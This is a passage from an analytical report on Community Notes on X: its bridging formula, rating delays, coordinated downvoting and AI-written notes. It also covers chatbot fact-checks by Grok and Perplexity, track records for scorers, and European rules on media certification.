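Disclosure leaves the decision with the scorer, but X's Community Notes system gives it to users. Contributors write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule is meant to stop either political side from imposing its own grades.

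Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe the formula that predicts each rating:

rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater term measures how generous a rater usually is. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking raters to declare one. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers, which in practice line up with political left and right. The note term is the support that generosity and viewpoint can't explain, and it has to reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

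Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters on the left who find it helpful | 80% | 100% |
| Raters on the right who find it helpful | 80% | 20% |
| Note viewpoint | 0 | −0.4 |
| Note term | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Result | Shown | Not shown |

The formula predicts a rating for Note B of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 from a rater on the left and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 from a rater on the right. If 90 of Note B's 100 raters are on the left, 92 percent of all its raters will find it helpful, compared with 80 percent for Note A. A simple vote would then favour Note B, but the formula would still give it 0.3.

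This example leaves out one hurdle. The software pulls every note term towards zero until enough people have rated the note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the effect is like adding about nine ratings with zero support:

adjusted note term = average support × ratings / (ratings + 9)

Note A has an average support of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. After ten ratings it would be at 0.26. The rule stops a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met all the other main conditions and estimates that 34 percent of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. Many never will, because 44 percent of the older notes in that group got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

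Agreement across the divide is also an imperfect test of truth. Because each side has something close to a veto, a correct note about a subject that splits people by party can stay hidden however good its evidence is. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, describes notes with dozens of mostly positive ratings that the system holds back because the support comes from one side.

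The system also accounts for only one divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X's scorer still represents a viewpoint as a single number. In the German survey of news outlets described earlier, people's attitude to mainstream media mattered more than whether they leaned left or right. If the single number captures only left and right, a note can appear to bridge a divide even though only people who trust the mainstream press support it.

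### Effects, delays and gaps

In a survey experiment that Twitter ran in April 2022, people who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's main claim. When Twitter tested notes on the live platform, randomly chosen users who saw them were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. But the notes did not clearly change how accurate people said the posts were. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accept that a claim is false but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

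The public benefits much less than one would expect from these figures, because notes arrive late. X's Community Notes team cites an outside study in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. But according to research that Laprevotte cites, a post has typically had about 80 percent of its engagement by then. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note prevents 46 percent of the remaining 20 percent, or about 9 percent of all reposts.

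Laprevotte reports that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and that only 9 percent ever appear. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the note gets a verdict, so writing notes faster would remove only part of the delay.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) also found that 30 percent of the notes displayed between November 2022 and July 2024 later disappeared. Some of this is the system working as it should, since raters can vote down a bad note. But organised groups can also vote down a good one. Columbia Journalism Review describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of its posts. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused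 this, but the magazine's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one.

Coverage is sparse even for posts that readers doubt. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify. Contributors had written notes on 16 percent of them, and X displayed a note on 3.3 percent.

X's rules also allow only notes that call a post misleading to appear. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that one of these posts was *not* misleading, and X displayed none of them. If a fact-checker or chatbot wrongly labels an accurate post false, contributors can't use Community Notes to defend it publicly. This matters because Grok judged 51 percent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. That share depends on Grok's judgement, though a second AI model, from Perplexity, agreed with most of the verdicts it could check.

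Laprevotte proposes using precedent to reduce the backlog. A note would be published if it passed some safeguards against manipulation and its ratings were at least as strong, on eight separate measures, as those of several notes X had already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75 percent of the notes X had published and 35,945 others, which a sample of raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. The rule could make decisions easier to contest, since anyone whose note failed could ask which precedent it fell short of. But for notes published by both systems, the rule was only 0.9 hours faster at the median, and nobody has tried it on a live platform, where people would adapt to it.

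Other platforms have copied the idea with less openness. X publishes its code and data, which allowed outsiders to do all this research. Meta says in *Community Notes* that its system also looks for agreement among people who normally disagree, but its algorithm is closed. Laprevotte reports that Meta published only 6 percent of proposed notes and considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

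### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though human contributors still decide which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, which X's own team runs. Software picks posts likely to need a note, and two versions of Grok search the web and write drafts. Filters then discard drafts that raters would probably reject. If the first ratings are poor, the system withdraws the note.

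In June 2026 this system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those displayed, while using 22 percent of contributors' ratings. X now displays 86 percent more notes a day than before it had AI writers. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no note from a human, so much of the increase seems to be new coverage.

Whether AI notes are better than human ones is harder to say, because two good datasets seem to point in opposite directions.

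| | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| One AI writer and humans on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street Institute's comparison favours AI partly because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) avoided that problem by comparing notes on the same posts. But their AI had to wait for users to flag a post, and two-thirds of the human notes on shared posts came first. Late notes get fewer ratings, which the formula penalises. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18). The AI's advantage was largest among raters in the political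 centre and shrank towards both extremes, more steeply on the right.

All of this measures approval. X's team trained its system on notes that people had found helpful, so it is good at writing notes that raters like. Raters usually reward clear wording and solid sources, but they could also approve of a fluent note with a mistake in it. The best evidence on accuracy is a 2024 study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on covid vaccines were entirely accurate. That result is reassuring but narrow, and it predates the AI writers.

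The concentration of power over the notes is a bigger worry. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, warned that this power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By June, most of it had passed to X. If X's note writer and its chatbot, Grok, tend to make the same mistakes, a user who asks Grok about a mistaken note may take the repeated mistake for confirmation. Human raters are supposed to catch such errors, but they have become the bottleneck. R Street Institute found that AI notes waited a median of 6.0 hours for a verdict and human notes 6.3.

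X is also testing notes that people can help revise as well as rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that an experienced contributor flags a post, an AI drafts the note, and others rate it and suggest changes the AI can use in a new version. This goes further than most trust grades, because an objection can lead to a better note as well as a lower rating.

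### Chatbots as a second opinion

A reader who disagrees with a grade can ask a chatbot and get an answer almost at once. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. When a Community Note appeared on one of the same posts, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one called the post true and the other false. The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

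| Comparison | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Grok and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 64.0% |

The chatbots did slightly worse than the professionals. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. The low agreement among professionals matters as much as the gap, because it means that experts wouldn't settle on a verdict for many of these posts, and readers can't see that disagreement in a confident one-line answer.

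The version of Grok available to software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the version that answered people on X. An audit that tests only the developers' version can therefore overestimate how often the public version agrees with fact-checkers.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People who asked Grok for fact-checks on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

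Chatbots may also weaken slower forms of challenge, such as Community Notes. Indicator reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Something else could have caused the drop, since the study had only a projected trend for comparison. If Grok did cause it, users were relying on one company's answers instead of a public process that anyone could join.

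### Several scorers with public track records

Having several scorers protects outlets from the mistakes or owner of any single one, although, as the earlier calculation showed, a majority vote helps little when the scorers share errors. Independent errors make the majority more reliable, but they also make it easier for a reader to find a scorer that supports a false belief. Suppose a reader holds such a belief and consults five scorers, each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one supports the belief is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if the scorers always agree. The party split between users of Grok and Perplexity suggests that some people already choose scorers that favor their views, although it could also reflect which chatbot they happened to know.

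A public track record would give readers a better reason to choose one scorer over another. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes something similar for public figures. An AI system would collect a person's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened and the promises with what the person did. Readers would see a score for each type, and could inspect the individual judgements or change the method. Forethought estimates the cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed, which is affordable if many readers share the result.

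The same approach would work for scorers. Each would publish dated grades that it couldn't later alter, and an outside group would compare them with court findings, official data and corrections as they appeared. It takes about 280 checked verdicts to tell a scorer that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 85 percent. One organisation could do this checking for all readers.

Such records only partly solve the problem of shared errors, because a language model that checks the grades may share the scorers' mistaken beliefs. Predictions are less vulnerable to this problem because they can be checked against what happens. Forethought also suggests "flip tests", which work like the name-swapping experiments described earlier and can expose a bias that every scorer shares.

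Scorers would also protect their records. Forethought worries that its tool would reward people for saying only boring things and deleting statements that aged badly. A scorer could likewise grade famous outlets and obvious hoaxes and skip the hard cases. One remedy is to make all scorers grade the same randomly chosen articles.

Flattery, where a tool favours the sources its user already trusts, is harder to prevent. For controversial subjects, Forethought suggests letting users specify which sources they trust. This respects disagreement, but a user who trusts only partisan sites would get a track record that makes those sites look reliable. Forethought also expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival tools. A platform could limit the damage by showing several scorers' verdicts side by side by default, so that readers see the disagreement before choosing one.

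### Outside standards and European law

Outlets can also seek independent certification. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, started the Journalism Trust Initiative in 2018, and the European Committee for Standardization published its standard the following year. An outlet answers questions about its ownership, funding, corrections and editorial rules, then publishes the answers. It can pay an outside auditor to verify them and certify the outlet. By 2025 about 2,000 outlets had joined, though far fewer had completed an audit.

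The standard reduces scorers' power over outlets, because an outlet chooses to take part, knows the questions in advance and deals with an auditor who doesn't sell exclusion lists. It covers only procedure, so a certified outlet can still publish a misleading story. An accurate website run by two people may never apply. If an audit cost €5,000, it would take 0.05 percent of the annual revenue of an outlet that earns €10 million, but 5 percent for one that earns €100,000. A search engine that ranked certified outlets higher would therefore favour established publishers, even if the auditors were fair.

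Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, gives some outlets a legal right to reply before a platform restricts their content. It has applied since August 2025 and covers very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An outlet can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, discloses its owners, follows recognised editorial standards or answers to a regulator, and doesn't publish AI-generated material without human review. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must give the outlet its reasons, and normally 24 hours to reply, before it suspends the outlet's content or makes it less visible for breaking platform rules.

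This addresses the problem of invisible demotion, but the platform still makes the final decision. There are also exceptions, for instance for illegal content and for measures against systemic risks under the EU's Digital Services Act. Some critics of the article fear that propaganda sites will declare themselves independent media and gain a day in which a false story can spread. Others object that the article creates a privileged class of publishers, because a large newspaper usually belongs to a press council already, while a new site or a lone reporter may have no recognised body to join.

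Under Article 18, a platform that doubts an outlet's claim about its editorial standards has to check with the relevant regulator or self-regulatory body. Where the government controls the regulator, officials gain some influence over who counts as a journalist, a risk that NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC makes easy to imagine. Article 18 also applies only to platforms. An outlet can use it to demand reasons when a social network hides one of its stories for breaking the rules, but not when a rating company marks the outlet down or an AI search engine leaves it out.
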